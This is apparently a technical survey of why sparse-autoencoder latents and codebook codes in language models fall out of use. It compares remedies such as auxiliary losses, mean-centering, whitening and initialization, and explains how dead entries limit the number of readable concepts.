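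AuxK can also fail on data where a large mean is not the suspected cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a similar auxiliary loss on their artificial activations and counted dead latents over 1 million samples. Dead latents still became more common at the lowest setting, which averaged 15 active latents per sample. This happened in BatchTopK SAEs, which select the highest scores across a whole batch instead of for each input, and especially in Matryoshka SAEs.

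These latents did fire occasionally, but far less than once per window, so they would have counted as dead most of the time and been eligible for the auxiliary loss. They still didn't become useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs settle into poor local minima. An auxiliary loss adapted to the Matryoshka structure left fewer dead latents and produced a better SAE.

### Reaching latents with negative scores

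Replacing the ReLU in AuxK with a leaky ReLU could allow latents with negative scores to get a gradient. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative scores by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to zero, so its slope is never zero.

This change alone may do little at the start of training, because a latent must also be among the k_aux highest-scoring dead ones to get a gradient. In an SAE with 8,192 latents and γ = 5, about 480 latents start out live. About half of all latents have positive scores on any one token, so more than 3,500 dead latents do. These would fill all k_aux = 512 places, and latents with negative scores would still get no gradient. A leaky version could matter later, once most of the latents with positive scores have revived, or if it reserved places for latents that never score above zero.

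Anthropic took a more direct route in January 2025 with what it calls the pre-act loss, which it uses with JumpReLU SAEs. The idea is to penalize every latent for the distance between its score s_i and its firing threshold θ_i whenever the score is below the threshold:

L_P = λ_P · Σ ReLU(θ_i − s_i)·‖d_i‖, with λ_P = 0.000003.

(Anthropic's published formula has the latent's final activation in place of s_i. Taken literally, that would give the encoder no gradient, because the final activation of an inactive latent is always zero. The name of the loss and the description both suggest that Anthropic means the score.)

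While a latent is inactive, the pre-act loss raises its score at a constant rate, however negative the score is. Anthropic's JumpReLU SAEs compute the score as s_i = w_i·x + b_i, so each token where the latent is inactive moves the encoder vector w_i slightly in the direction of x. If the latent is always inactive, these updates together move w_i in the direction of the mean activation μ. This raises w_i·μ, the constant shift that keeps latents dead when the mean is large. The loss therefore acts directly on dead latents that AuxK can't reach.

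The weakness of the pre-act loss is that it doesn't account for what a latent would contribute to the reconstruction. AuxK trains a dead latent to reconstruct the remaining error, while the pre-act loss only makes the latent more likely to fire. Once the latent fires, the reconstruction loss still has to train it to be useful.

The pre-act loss also acts on live latents whenever they are inactive, which is on nearly every token. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 is inactive on the other 9,999, so λ_P has to be very small. Anthropic scales it down relative to the other loss terms by roughly the fraction of tokens on which a typical latent fires.

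Anthropic calls the pre-act loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but gives no counts. Its setup also initializes the encoder biases so that every latent starts out firing at a chosen rate, which Anthropic considers important for avoiding dead latents. Anthropic did not extensively test each part of the setup, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the loss alone.

### Moving codes that were not selected

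Codebook researchers have mostly tried to make every code move with the data, even when no activation selects it. Three approaches do this in different ways.

**Soft assignments** replace the single selected code with a weighted average of all codes during training. Code j gets a weight proportional to exp(sim(a, c_j)/τ), where a higher temperature τ spreads the weights more evenly. Every code contributes to the output, so every code gets a gradient. In the two-dimensional example with the original e₄ = (0, −1), the activation (3, 1) gives e₄ a weight of 14% at τ = 1 but only about 3 in a million at τ = 0.1. A high temperature gives more unused codes a non-negligible gradient, but it also trains the later layers on a blend that they won't receive once the model selects codes normally. At τ = 1 the blend is (0.43, 0.13), while the normal output is (1, 0).

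A kernel passes part of a selected code's movement to other codes and moves nearby codes more than distant ones. Lu and colleagues use this to counter encoder drift in image models. In their learning-rate experiment, codebook usage stayed nearly stable, but they also replaced inactive codes, so it is unclear how much moving the unselected codes contributes on its own.

SimVQ, a method for image models, computes each code with **a shared map**, c_j = W·v_j, where v_j is a fixed vector and W is a matrix used by the whole codebook. Training updates W, so a gradient from one selected code can move all the others.

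The table below shows how the unused code e₄ moves under each of these approaches after one pass over the activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (−2, 1), which select e₁, e₂ and e₃. Movements are in multiples of a small step size. The reconstruction error is the only loss, W starts as the identity, and the soft weights count as constants.

| Training rule | Movement of e₄ |
|---|---|
| Only selected codes move | (0, 0) |
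| Soft assignments, τ = 1 | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Gaussian kernel of width 1 | (0.5, 1.0) |
| Shared matrix | (−1, −2) |
| Shared matrix plus a shared constant vector | (1, 2) |

All three activations have positive second coordinates, so e₄ has to move upward to become useful. Soft assignments and the kernel both move it upward. The shared matrix moves it downward, because a linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so as e₂ grows upward to fit (1, 3), e₄ grows downward by the same amount. Adding a constant vector to the map corrects this by shifting every code toward the mean of the data.

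The same should hold in a language model whose activations share a large mean. If the fixed vectors v_j point in random directions, multiplying them by a matrix still leaves about half the codes pointing away from the mean, whereas adding a shared constant can move the whole codebook at once.

These approaches can also harm rare codes that already work. A code for an uncommon topic gets few gradients of its own, and a kernel or shared map also moves it in response to tokens unrelated to that topic. Over a million tokens, those movements could pull the code away from its concept. AuxK avoids this problem for live entries because it trains only the dead ones.

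### AuxK in a codebook layer

AuxK could in principle be added to the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues, but the version given here is untested and unpublished. Let a be the activation that enters the codebook after layer norm, and y the sum of the k selected codes.

1. Mark a code as dead if the layer has not selected it for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error e = a − y and treat it as a constant.
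3. Find the m dead codes with the highest cosine similarity to e, and add them up to get ê.
4. Add α·‖e − ê‖² to the training loss, which becomes L_LM + λ·L_MSE + α·‖e − ê‖².

Each of the m codes then gets the gradient −2α(e − ê) and moves toward the part of the error their sum doesn't yet cover. A codebook has no ReLU, so it avoids the problem AuxK has in SAEs, where the ReLU blocks the gradient to some dead latents.

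An SAE can use 512 dead latents to reconstruct a small error because it can give each one a small activation. A codebook has no such coefficients and adds each code at full length, so the sum of hundreds of codes that point roughly toward the error would far overshoot it. All the chosen codes would also get exactly the same gradient, which does nothing to make them represent different things. Setting m to 1, or at most to about k, would reduce both problems.

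A more serious difficulty is that each code has only one vector, so a code that matches the error is selected only if it also resembles the whole activation. Suppose training has stretched e₁ to (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 1) on the activation (3, 1). A dead code fitted to that error would become (0, 1). Its cosine similarity with the activation would be 0.32, compared with 0.95 for e₁. At k = 1 the codebook would still select e₁ for this token, leaving the dead code unused.

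A better target is the vector that would make the output exactly a if the dead code replaced one of the k selected codes. If the replaced code is c_w, the least similar of the k, that target is e + c_w. At k = 1 the target is the activation itself, so the loss gradually moves the dead code toward the activation, while a restart places it there in one step. The loss closely resembles the moving anchors of *Online Clustered Codebook*.

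The two methods also differ in what happens to the error. The language model still computes with whatever an SAE misses, so a latent that explains the error describes information available to the model. A codebook discards its error, and fine-tuning has adapted the later layers to its absence. A code fitted to the error might restore information that those layers no longer need, or that never affected the next-token prediction.

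The language-modelling loss could help choose more useful codes. Adding a dead code c_j to the output y changes this loss by approximately c_j·∂L_LM/∂y. The training code already computes that gradient, so it could pick the dead codes with the most negative product instead of those most similar to the error. The approximation is reliable only for small changes to the output, and adding a whole code is rarely small, so each candidate would need checking with an extra forward pass.

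## Starting conditions and selection rules that keep entries in use

Resampling and auxiliary losses act on entries that have already stopped firing. Many entries die because of their starting values or how they compete for selection, and researchers can change both before training begins.

### Centering the activations

Mean-centering removes the constant shift that a large mean activation adds to every latent's score. One way to do this is to compute the mean μ over a sample of activations and train the SAE on x − μ. Initializing the SAE's bias b to μ has the same effect on scores at the start of training, because the SAE subtracts b before encoding.

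Simon and colleagues counted dead latents at initialization with and without centering, using no auxiliary loss in either case. Centering lowered the share of dead latents from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

A small sample of activations is enough to estimate the mean for centering, provided it comes from many different texts. The average of N independent activations differs from the true mean by about ‖σ‖/√N, so centering on it leaves an outlier severity of about 1/√N, or 0.03 for 1,000 activations. Even at γ = 1, the formula for death by ReLU gives only one dead latent in 100,000.

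In language models, latents can still die after centering. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) start b at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. This also removes most of a constant offset. When they trained standard SAEs on Qwen3-8B without AuxK, more than 60% of the latents were dead at every layer they tested. Simon and colleagues could avoid dead latents on all their language models, but those models were much smaller.

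### Whitening

Centering also doesn't help latents that die because the activations vary mostly along a few directions. PCA whitening addresses this in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from each activation.
2. Rotate the result so that each coordinate is one principal component.
3. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.

Before whitening, the score of a latent with unit encoder vector w has a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. After whitening, the standard deviation is 1 for every unit vector, so no latent has an advantage because of its direction. This is how whitening eliminated the dead latents that remained after centering in the DNA model Evo1.

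But whitening also changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct. In Evo1, 4 of 4,096 components hold 99% of the variance, so a major component has on average about 100,000 times the variance of a minor one. If the loss is measured on whitened activations, an error along a minor component counts about 100,000 times as much as before, relative to an equal error along a major one. If the minor components are mostly noise, the revived latents will represent noise. Whitening only the encoder's input and measuring the loss on the original activations would avoid this, but then latents for minor components would reduce the loss very little by firing.

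### Starting weights and biases

A latent that fires can still die if its output makes the reconstruction worse. Suppose a single latent fires with activation s and has the unit decoder direction d. Its output changes the squared error on the activation x by

s² − 2s(d·x).

If a latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector d and the biases are zero, its score on an input x is s = d·x, and activating it lowers the error by s². If the encoder vector is unrelated to d, then d·x averages about zero and the error rises by about s², so training lowers the latent's score on the tokens that activate it. Tied initialization, which Gao and colleagues used alongside AuxK, avoids this by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

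In a real SAE, many latents fire together and their outputs overlap, so an encoder at full scale can overshoot. Naihin and Stambler multiply the transpose by 0.1 in their standard SAE. Anthropic's January 2025 setup multiplies it by n/m, where n is the number of activation coordinates and m is the number of latents.

Transposing does nothing for latents that never fire, so Anthropic also sets the encoder biases. It runs a sample of data through the untrained SAE and chooses each latent's bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of the inputs. With 1 million latents, each fires on 1% of inputs, or about 330 times per training step at Anthropic's batch size of 32,768. About 10,000 latents fire on each input at first, and the sparsity penalty then rises linearly from zero over the whole run. (The rule only makes sense for SAEs with more than 10,000 latents.)

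These biases also counteract a large mean. If the values of w_i·x are roughly normal with mean w_i·μ and standard deviation s_i, and the latent fires above a threshold θ, the rule gives

b_i = θ − w_i·μ − z·s_i, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − 10,000/m).

The second term cancels the constant shift, as centering would. The third makes it easier to select latents whose scores vary little, so latents along low-variance directions fire as often as the rest. That may be why Anthropic can start its decoder bias at zero.

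Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, report informally that they fixed dead latents by switching to the optimizers Muon or Signum, or by lowering k linearly during training, but they gave no counts. Signum moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by its recent average gradient, so it avoids the oversized step that Adam takes when a long-inactive latent fires again. Another experimenter nearly eliminated dead latents by adding a small penalty on differences between the latents' average scores. A large mean activation creates such differences.

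### Starting codes at cluster centres

For codebooks, k-means initialization can provide a good starting point. It groups a sample of activations into clusters and places one code at the centre of each, so every code begins with some activations nearby. Tamkin and colleagues report no benefit from it, but they give no figures and don't say what they measured.

CLVQ-VAE, which Garg and colleagues present in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, does use k-means initialization. It reads concepts from a frozen model with a single codebook of 400 codes, trained to predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's:

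1. An encoder changes the earlier activation x slightly, to z = (1 − α)·x + α·LN(Wx + b), where LN is layer norm. Training adjusts α, but it can't exceed 0.5.
2. The codebook finds the five codes nearest to z and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−distance²/τ) and τ = 1.
3. A six-layer transformer predicts the later layer's activations from the selected codes. It can also read the encoder's outputs directly through cross-attention.
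4. Each code moves to a running average of the vectors assigned to it.

Step 4 can't revive a dead code. When a code gets no new assignments, its running sum and count shrink by the same factor, so the code doesn't move.

### What affects code use in CLVQ-VAE

Garg and colleagues measured code use by perplexity, the effective number of codes in use. It can't exceed the number of live codes, so a perplexity of 211 means that at least 211 of the 400 codes are live. They varied how far the encoder may change its input, using film reviews and the language model RoBERTa:

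| Mixing weight α | Perplexity at the start | After 10 epochs | At the end | Best validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0 | 238 | 237 | 237 | 0.045 |
| fixed at 0.1 | 181 | 232 | 231 | 0.040 |
| fixed at 0.4 | 2 | 127 | 157 | 0.036 |
| learned, up to 0.5 | 2 | 199 | 211 | 0.033 |
| learned, up to 1 | 2 | 26 | 63 | 0.033 |
| fixed at 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 0.033 |
| fixed at 1 | 1 | 2 | 147 | 0.032 |

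The first column of results shows how easily k-means initialization can stop helping. The cluster centres describe the unmodified activations, which are what the codebook receives when α = 0, and it then uses its codes widely. When α is learned with the 0.5 limit, it starts at around 0.28, and the codebook effectively uses two codes. The encoder's randomly initialized layer has probably moved the activations away from all the centres at once, much as in Fang and colleagues' experiment with separated disks.

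Most of the codes then come back into use. Neither random sampling nor the commitment loss, which pulls encoder outputs toward their codes, explains the recovery. Always picking the nearest code gives a final perplexity of 207, compared with 211 for sampling among five. Removing the commitment loss gives 213, compared with 210 at the default weight of 0.1. The remaining possible causes are the moving averages and the training of the encoder, which Garg and colleagues did not test separately.

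The small effect of sampling is probably due to the temperature τ. At τ = 1, a code whose squared distance is 10 larger than the nearest code's is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked, and differences of that size are plausible for activations with 768 coordinates. At τ = 3, the ratio is about 28. Perplexity rose to 220 at that setting.

A strong commitment loss had a much larger effect, but a harmful one. At a weight of 1, perplexity fell to 24 on the film reviews and from 164 to 31 on a dataset of toxic comments. Although this loss should limit encoder drift, if only two codes are in use at the start, a strong pull toward them can make the collapse permanent. Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks have no such loss, which is mildly reassuring.

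Using more codes didn't by itself improve predictions. The two versions with a learned α reached the same validation loss, although one used more than three times as many codes as the other. The transformer in step 3 can read the unquantized activations, so it may not need the codes much.

Adding codes brought diminishing returns, with perplexity rising from 30 at 50 codes to 139 at 400 and 185 at 1,200. The table above gives a perplexity of 211 for a codebook of 400 codes, and Garg and colleagues don't explain the difference. Comparisons within one ablation experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

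### Why k-means might help in one case and not in the other

The two results don't directly contradict each other, because neither paper reports how initialization affects the number of live codes. Garg and colleagues compared k-means with random initialization only on their concept evaluations, where k-means usually did better. Their "random" codes are copies of real activations, so they contain the mean and lie close to the data. K-means might show a larger benefit over codes in arbitrary directions.

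If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that Tamkin and colleagues fine-tune the whole model. Cluster centres computed on the original model become outdated on the first forward pass, as soon as an earlier codebook changes the input to a later one. Fine-tuning then keeps moving the activations. The CLVQ-VAE table shows the damage a single untrained layer can do, and Lu and colleagues saw codebook use fall in image models even after they placed the codes at cluster centres. By contrast, CLVQ-VAE's input comes from a frozen model, and the limit on α keeps the encoder's output fairly close to that input.

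Starting from cluster centres also causes a problem when several codes are summed. A cluster centre approximates a whole activation well, which suits k = 1. With k = 8, the sum of eight similar centres is about eight times too long, so training has to change the codes substantially before they work together. Dividing the centres by k would correct the length, but the eight codes would still represent roughly the same thing.

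Tamkin and colleagues' ablation with a frozen model would be a good place to test k-means again, although earlier codebooks would still change later inputs.

### Cosine scores in sparse autoencoders

A standard SAE's dot product, unlike a codebook's cosine similarity, grows with the length of the activation. Naihin and Stambler argue that this length is mostly irrelevant to the model, because modern transformers normalize the residual stream before each attention or MLP block. Their SAEs use BatchTopK selection, so tokens with long activations can take up a disproportionate share of the latent activations kept in each batch.

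They replace the dot product with

s_i = e^b · ‖x_c‖^a · cos(x_c, w_i) + b_enc,i,

where x_c is the activation after subtracting the SAE's bias. With a = 0 the score depends only on the angle, apart from the constants, and with a = 1 it is a scaled dot product with a unit encoder vector. Training chooses a. When all latents shared one exponent, it settled at about 0.26. When each latent had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

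With AuxK, both the standard and the cosine SAEs had almost no dead latents. To see the effect of the score alone, Naihin and Stambler turned AuxK off and trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 50 million tokens from Qwen3-8B:

| Layer | Dead, dot product | Dead, cosine with one exponent per latent | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | about 6,400 → 9,700 |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | about 2,800 → 4,500 |
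| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | about 3,600 → 11,800 |

On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, the share of dead entries fell from 54–69% to at most 0.1%. But at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 85.3% of entries were dead in the version with one shared exponent, slightly more than with the dot product.

In an early test, plain cosine similarity, without the factor in front, left 97% of latents dead. At layer 27, a typical activation has a length of about 407, but 80 active latents with unit decoder directions and activations of at most 1 can produce a vector of length 80 at most, and only about 9 if the directions are perpendicular. The error therefore comes mostly from the reconstruction being too short, so it provides little information about which directions the latents should have.

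The starting scale can also be too large. Naihin and Stambler normally start the factor e^b at √d, which is 64 for Qwen3-8B. In an early layer of Mistral-7B, where activations have a length of only about 6, this starting value left every latent dead. They fixed this by starting e^b at the average activation length whenever that length is more than double or less than half √d.

Giving each latent an independent exponent caused a different failure. At layer 27, the exponents of latents that happened to fire more often grew, which increased those latents' scores on long activations and raised the score other latents needed to fire. About 43,000 of 65,536 latents died within 500 training steps. The final version uses a shared exponent plus a small offset for each latent, and only 0.4% of latents were dead in the same test.

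### What this implies for codebooks

These results don't show that cosine similarity keeps codes in use. The finite-state-machine model selects by cosine similarity, and 93% of its codes are dead. A codebook also selects k codes separately for each token, so an activation's length can't change the ranking even with a dot product. Part of the benefit in BatchTopK SAEs therefore can't occur in a codebook.

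Under a dot product, though, a long code can outscore a short one that points in a better direction. Tamkin and colleagues found that their codes tended to grow during training, so the longest codes could have dominated the selection. When Naihin and Stambler stopped normalizing the encoder vectors in the version with a shared exponent, vectors that grew large dominated the selection, and 93% of latents died. This is a good reason for codebooks to keep cosine similarity.

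Codebooks also avoid the problem that made plain cosine scoring fail in SAEs, because layer norm gives their inputs roughly equal lengths and the codes can grow until their sum has the right length.

The subtraction before the cosine may be the more useful idea to borrow. Naihin and Stambler measure the angle from a point near the centre of the activations, while a codebook uses the origin, from which a large mean makes all activations point in similar directions. In the two-dimensional example with k = 2, subtracting the mean first would bring the unused code e₄ into use on the same two activations as in the SAE.

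The layer would then add the mean back to its output once, so the codes would only have to represent what varies between tokens. Fine-tuning moves the activations, so the layer would need a running estimate of the mean. A codebook could also use a version of Anthropic's biases by adding a constant to each code's similarity, chosen so that every code is selected at some minimum rate at the start. Both ideas are untested in codebook language models.

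### How k and grouping change the competition

Raising k gives more entries a chance on each token. For an untrained SAE with 8,192 latents and γ = 5, the TopK formula predicts these dead shares:

- 94% at k = 64
- 75% at k = 512
- 43% at k = 2,048

This suggests why EleutherAI's decreasing k can help. More latents receive gradients early on, and some become useful before k falls. Anthropic's rising sparsity penalty does much the same for its SAEs. A codebook would need a correction, because it adds codes without weights, so its output would shrink as k fell.

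Making the dictionary wider raises the share of dead latents. When Naihin and Stambler tripled the number of latents in their standard SAE and kept the number active per token the same, the dead share rose from 77.4% to 89.4%. The number of live latents still grew by about 40%.

For codebooks, the effect of k on use is less clear. Tamkin and colleagues trained several finite-state-machine models with codebooks on both attention heads and MLPs. The table includes the average number of selections per code over the 1.31 million evaluation tokens:

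| k | Codes per codebook | Average selections per code | Valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 131 | 63.65% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,621 | 76.32% |
| 16 | 20,000 | 1,049 | 91.53% |
| 128 | 20,000 | 8,389 | 95.82% |

Accuracy rises with k even where the average code is selected less often, as between k = 4 and k = 16. The model seems to benefit mainly from having more codes per token, not from selecting each code more often. The table lacks live-code counts for the larger values of k, so it doesn't show how many codes increasing k brought into use.

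Grouped codebooks split the 1,024-number MLP output into 16 chunks of 64 numbers, and each code competes for selection only with the others in its chunk. Every chunk selects at least one code, so at least 16 codes are active on each token.

Grouping can also limit the damage from a large mean to some of the codebooks. Suppose one of the 1,024 coordinates is always 160 and the rest vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With a single codebook, γ = 5. After splitting into 16 chunks, the chunk with the constant coordinate has γ ≈ 20, which is worse, but the other 15 have γ = 0, so the offset doesn't affect their codebooks. The drawback is that a concept spread over many coordinates no longer has a single code, because each chunk contains only part of it.

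The grouped model was also 4–5% more accurate and trained more stably when the codebooks' learning rate was ten times that of the language model. Lu and colleagues found that image codebooks collapsed when the encoder learned too fast for the codes to adjust. Raising the codes' learning rate should reduce that mismatch, but it only affects codes that are selected.

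## What unused entries do to the set of readable concepts

People name an entry by reading the text on which it fires. A dead entry never fires, so nobody can name it, and the number of live entries limits how many concepts people can name one by one. Simon and colleagues point out that a dictionary of 32,000 latents, 70% of them dead, represents at most 9,600 concepts. The practical loss depends on how many concepts there are to represent and how many live entries people can interpret.

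### Capacity falls more slowly than the number of names

In a codebook, dead codes reduce the number of nameable units much faster than they reduce the information the layer can transmit. With L live codes, of which the layer selects k, the capacity in bits is log₂ of the number of possible selections:

log₂ (L choose k) ≈ k·log₂ L − log₂ k!

With k = 8, a codebook can transmit 91 bits if it has 10,000 live codes and 64 bits if it has only 1,000. Losing 90% of the codes a person could name therefore reduces its capacity by only 29%.

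Raising k to 12 would restore the capacity of the 1,000 codes to 90.7 bits, but it wouldn't add any codes to name. Combinations of codes would carry more of the information instead. Tamkin and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a code that means happiness when it appears with a second code and cars when it appears with a third. A thousand codes form 499,500 pairs, too many to read through. They doubt that such combinations can get very complex, because the layer selects codes by cosine similarity.

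The limit on the number of readable concepts is slightly looser for an SAE than for a codebook, because one latent can in principle represent different features at low, medium and high activation. A reader would still have to notice these ranges and name each one separately.

The share of dead entries is a poor guide to this ceiling. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, the CLVQ-VAE codebook with 50 codes effectively used 60% of them, or about 30, while the one with 1,200 codes effectively used only 15%, or about 180.

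### The ceiling in the finite-state machine

Tamkin and colleagues' finite-state machine is a good test of whether dead codes limit the set of readable concepts, because its features are known. The first MLP has 9,989 dead codes, but its 11 live codes are enough to represent the ten digits, so the dead codes don't necessarily mean a concept is missing.

Tamkin and colleagues looked for two kinds of codes in the later MLPs, which have more to represent. State codes fire on the second digit of one of the 100 states, and state-plus-digit codes fire on the first digit of the state that follows a particular state. There are 686 possible state-plus-digit combinations, so a codebook would have to distinguish 786 contexts. With k = 1, each token selects a single code, so it would need at least 786 live codes.

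The MLP codebooks in layers 1 and 2 have 1,027 and 943 live codes, enough for each of the 786 contexts to have its own. The layer 3 codebook has only 247, so at most 246 contexts could each have their own code, and the other 540 would then have to share the last one.

Tamkin and colleagues measured this sharing by running the model on all valid two-digit and three-digit openings. They called a code pure if it fired on only one state, or on only one combination of state and digit. Purity was very high in early layers and declined in later ones. Contexts that shared a code had much more similar next-token predictions than random pairs of contexts. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that codes merge because later layers shift from identifying the state to predicting the next token.

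This merging does the model so little harm because the machine's rules often leave only one possible next digit. Each state leads to ten randomly chosen states out of 100. Once the model has seen a state and the first digit of the next one, only one second digit is possible in about 60% of the combinations. Ten codes, one for each digit, would be enough for all of these roughly 400 combinations.

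If a code in layer 3 fires on dozens of combinations that all lead to a 7, its activation shows that a 7 will probably come next but not which state the walk was in. To identify the state, the reader has to look at the codes in an earlier layer.

Dead codes didn't cause this merging. The layer 3 codebook had 9,753 unused codes and could have given every context its own code, but the training loss did little to reward that. Reviving those codes would let the codebook represent more concepts, but wouldn't necessarily separate the merged states. Some of the merging may also be a mistake, since only 64% of the steps this model generated were valid.

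### Why it can help to start with spare codes

If dead codes were pure waste, starting with fewer codes would cost nothing, but it made Tamkin and colleagues' models less accurate.

There are at least three possible reasons:

- A larger codebook has more random starting vectors, so it is more likely that some of them start near useful positions. This is the lottery ticket argument that Bricken and colleagues made for resampling.
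- Some codes may be useful early in training and then fall out of use as the model changes.
- A large share of codes may die whatever the size of the codebook. In the finite-state-machine model, the median codebook kept about 4% of its codes. At that rate, a codebook of 2,000 codes would end up with 80, too few to give each of the 100 states its own code.

Saving the codebooks at intervals during training would help distinguish these explanations. If many codes that are dead at the end were live earlier, that would support the second explanation. If most of them never fired, the first or third is more likely.

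It seems better to delete dead codes after training than to start with a smaller codebook. Deleting them doesn't change the model's outputs on the evaluation text, because no token there selected them, though it could change the output on a rare input outside that text. It also reduces computation, because codebook layers compare each activation with every code, dead or live. Tamkin and colleagues' largest model generated 69% fewer tokens per second than the model without codebooks. A faster search method reduced the slowdown to about 51%.

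### Concept recovery on a protein model

The best evidence on how dead latents affect concepts comes from ESM3, the protein model in which Simon and colleagues found many such latents. Biologists' detailed protein annotations in the Swiss-Prot database provide a list of concepts that doesn't depend on the SAE. Simon and colleagues used 187 of these concepts and counted one as captured if at least one latent detected it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's firings that are on the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's occurrences that make the latent fire).

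They trained SAEs of three sizes on a middle layer, with k = 16, and compared mean-centered SAEs with uncentered ones:

| Latents | Concepts captured, uncentered | Concepts captured, mean-centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered SAE captured 27 more concepts than the largest uncentered one, even though the larger SAE had four times as many latents and so four times as many chances to include a latent that passed the threshold.

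The ceiling alone can't explain the difference. In another experiment on the same layer, about 75% of the uncentered SAE's latents were dead at the end of training. If the share was similar here, the largest uncentered SAE had about 2,048 live latents. That is as many as the smallest centered SAE has in total and 11 times the number of concepts on the list, so the uncentered SAE's live latents must also have been less useful.

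A large mean activation can kill some latents and make others fire on nearly every input. A latent that always fires is live, but a reader can learn no more from it than from a dead one.

Simon and colleagues' results with layer norm support this. Normalizing each activation and rescaling it by √d, where d is its dimension, lowered the share of dead latents on this layer to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than the uncentered one. A fix that reduces dead latents can therefore also reduce the number of readable concepts.

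Other measures also favoured centering. On ESM3, it roughly doubled the number of latents with a monosemanticity score above 0.5, meaning that the inputs that most activated them were similar according to a separate model. On artificial activations with known feature directions, the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest match in the SAE was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

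The table doesn't show what a typical language model would lose. On GPT-2 and Pythia, whose activations have a small mean relative to their spread, centering hardly changed the number of dead latents. Even the best SAE in the table missed 60 of the 187 concepts, so having almost all latents live doesn't guarantee good coverage. Some of the missing concepts may not be represented at that layer, or may be spread over several latents, none of which passes the threshold alone.

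### Rare concepts are the first to go

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents and checked whether each SAE had a latent for individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They estimated how often each concept occurs by counting its name in the training data.

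Common concepts usually had their own latent, while rare ones usually did not. A concept had a 50% chance of having one at a frequency slightly below 1/L, where L is the number of *live* latents. The curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided once the researchers rescaled frequency by L.

This gives a way to estimate which concepts an SAE misses because of dead latents. Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million latents were live, so its frequency threshold was around one occurrence in 12 million tokens. If all 34 million had been live and the same rule had held, the threshold would have been around one in 34 million. The concepts missed because of dead latents would then be mostly those with frequencies between these two values.

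The number of concepts affected depends on how concept frequencies are distributed. Suppose they follow Zipf's law, so that the r-th most common concept has frequency A/r for some constant A. Setting A/r equal to the threshold 1/L, where L is the number of live latents, gives r = A·L, so the number of concepts above the threshold is proportional to the number of live latents. An SAE that lost 65% of its latents would then lose about 65% of its concepts, nearly all of them rare. This is a rough extrapolation from three SAEs, which also differed in total size.

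Applying the same rule to codebooks is even more speculative. The threshold would be about one in 10,000 tokens for a codebook with 10,000 live codes, and about one in 1,000, the frequency of a fairly common word, for a codebook with 1,000. But Tamkin and colleagues' largest model has 384 codebooks on its attention heads, and different heads can specialize in different rare concepts. Nobody has published a curve of coverage against frequency for such a model.

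### Why live entries outnumber readable concepts

The actual number of readable concepts is below the ceiling because some live entries have no single clear meaning and some share a meaning with another entry.

Some live entries have no meaning that people can find. Tamkin and colleagues could interpret most codes in their one-layer models, but they report that they could not interpret many codes in larger models. Even the finite-state-machine model had codes that fired in no recognizable pattern. In SAEs, the latents in the low-frequency cluster are live by most counts, but almost all of them are unreadable.

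An entry can also be meaningful but hard to read. One code in the TinyStories model fires in passages about fighting, but in one sentence it fires on "the" and not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. A reader who looks only at the words the code fires on would miss its meaning. Rarity makes the meaning harder to find, because a code that fires three times in the evaluation text gives the reader only three examples.

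Tests on selected entries don't measure how common such problems are. Tamkin and colleagues picked codes that appeared to have simple meanings, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote text-matching rules for those meanings. On average, the codes matched the rules with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons. This result is good evidence that readable codes exist, but it doesn't show what fraction of the live codes are readable.

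One concept can also take up several entries. To steer their largest model, Tamkin and colleagues selected several codes by hand for each of four topics:

| Topic | Codes found | Heads containing them | Texts mentioning the topic before steering | Texts mentioning the topic after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 18 | 4 | 2.5% | 75% |
| Football | 18 | 8 | 7.5% | 95% |
| Films | 12 | 5 | 27.5% | 90% |
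| Songs | 17 | 11 | 20% | 85% |

The last column gives the result of replacing all the codes selected in each of those heads with a topic code. The large increases show that the codes affect what the model writes, rather than merely firing alongside the topic. But the table lists 65 live codes for only four topics. These may not be duplicates, since one football code might respond to clubs and another to match reports, but counting each as a separate concept would probably overestimate how much the dictionary covers.

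Average interpretability scores that exclude dead entries can completely hide the loss. Suppose two dictionaries each have 1,000 entries. The first has 200 live entries, 90% of them readable, and the second has 800 live entries, 60% of them readable. The first scores higher but has only 180 readable entries, compared with 480 in the second. Counting readable entries after merging near-duplicates would avoid this problem.

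### How researchers evaluate small codebooks

CLVQ-VAE and a related method, VQLC, each have 400 codes. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) train VQLC to reconstruct the last-layer activations of a frozen model. VQLC treats the tokens that select the same code as one concept. If no token selects a code for 100 training steps, VQLC restarts it using the activations that the codebook currently approximates worst. In the comparisons with reported counts, VQLC found 397 to 399 concepts, so nearly every code was live.

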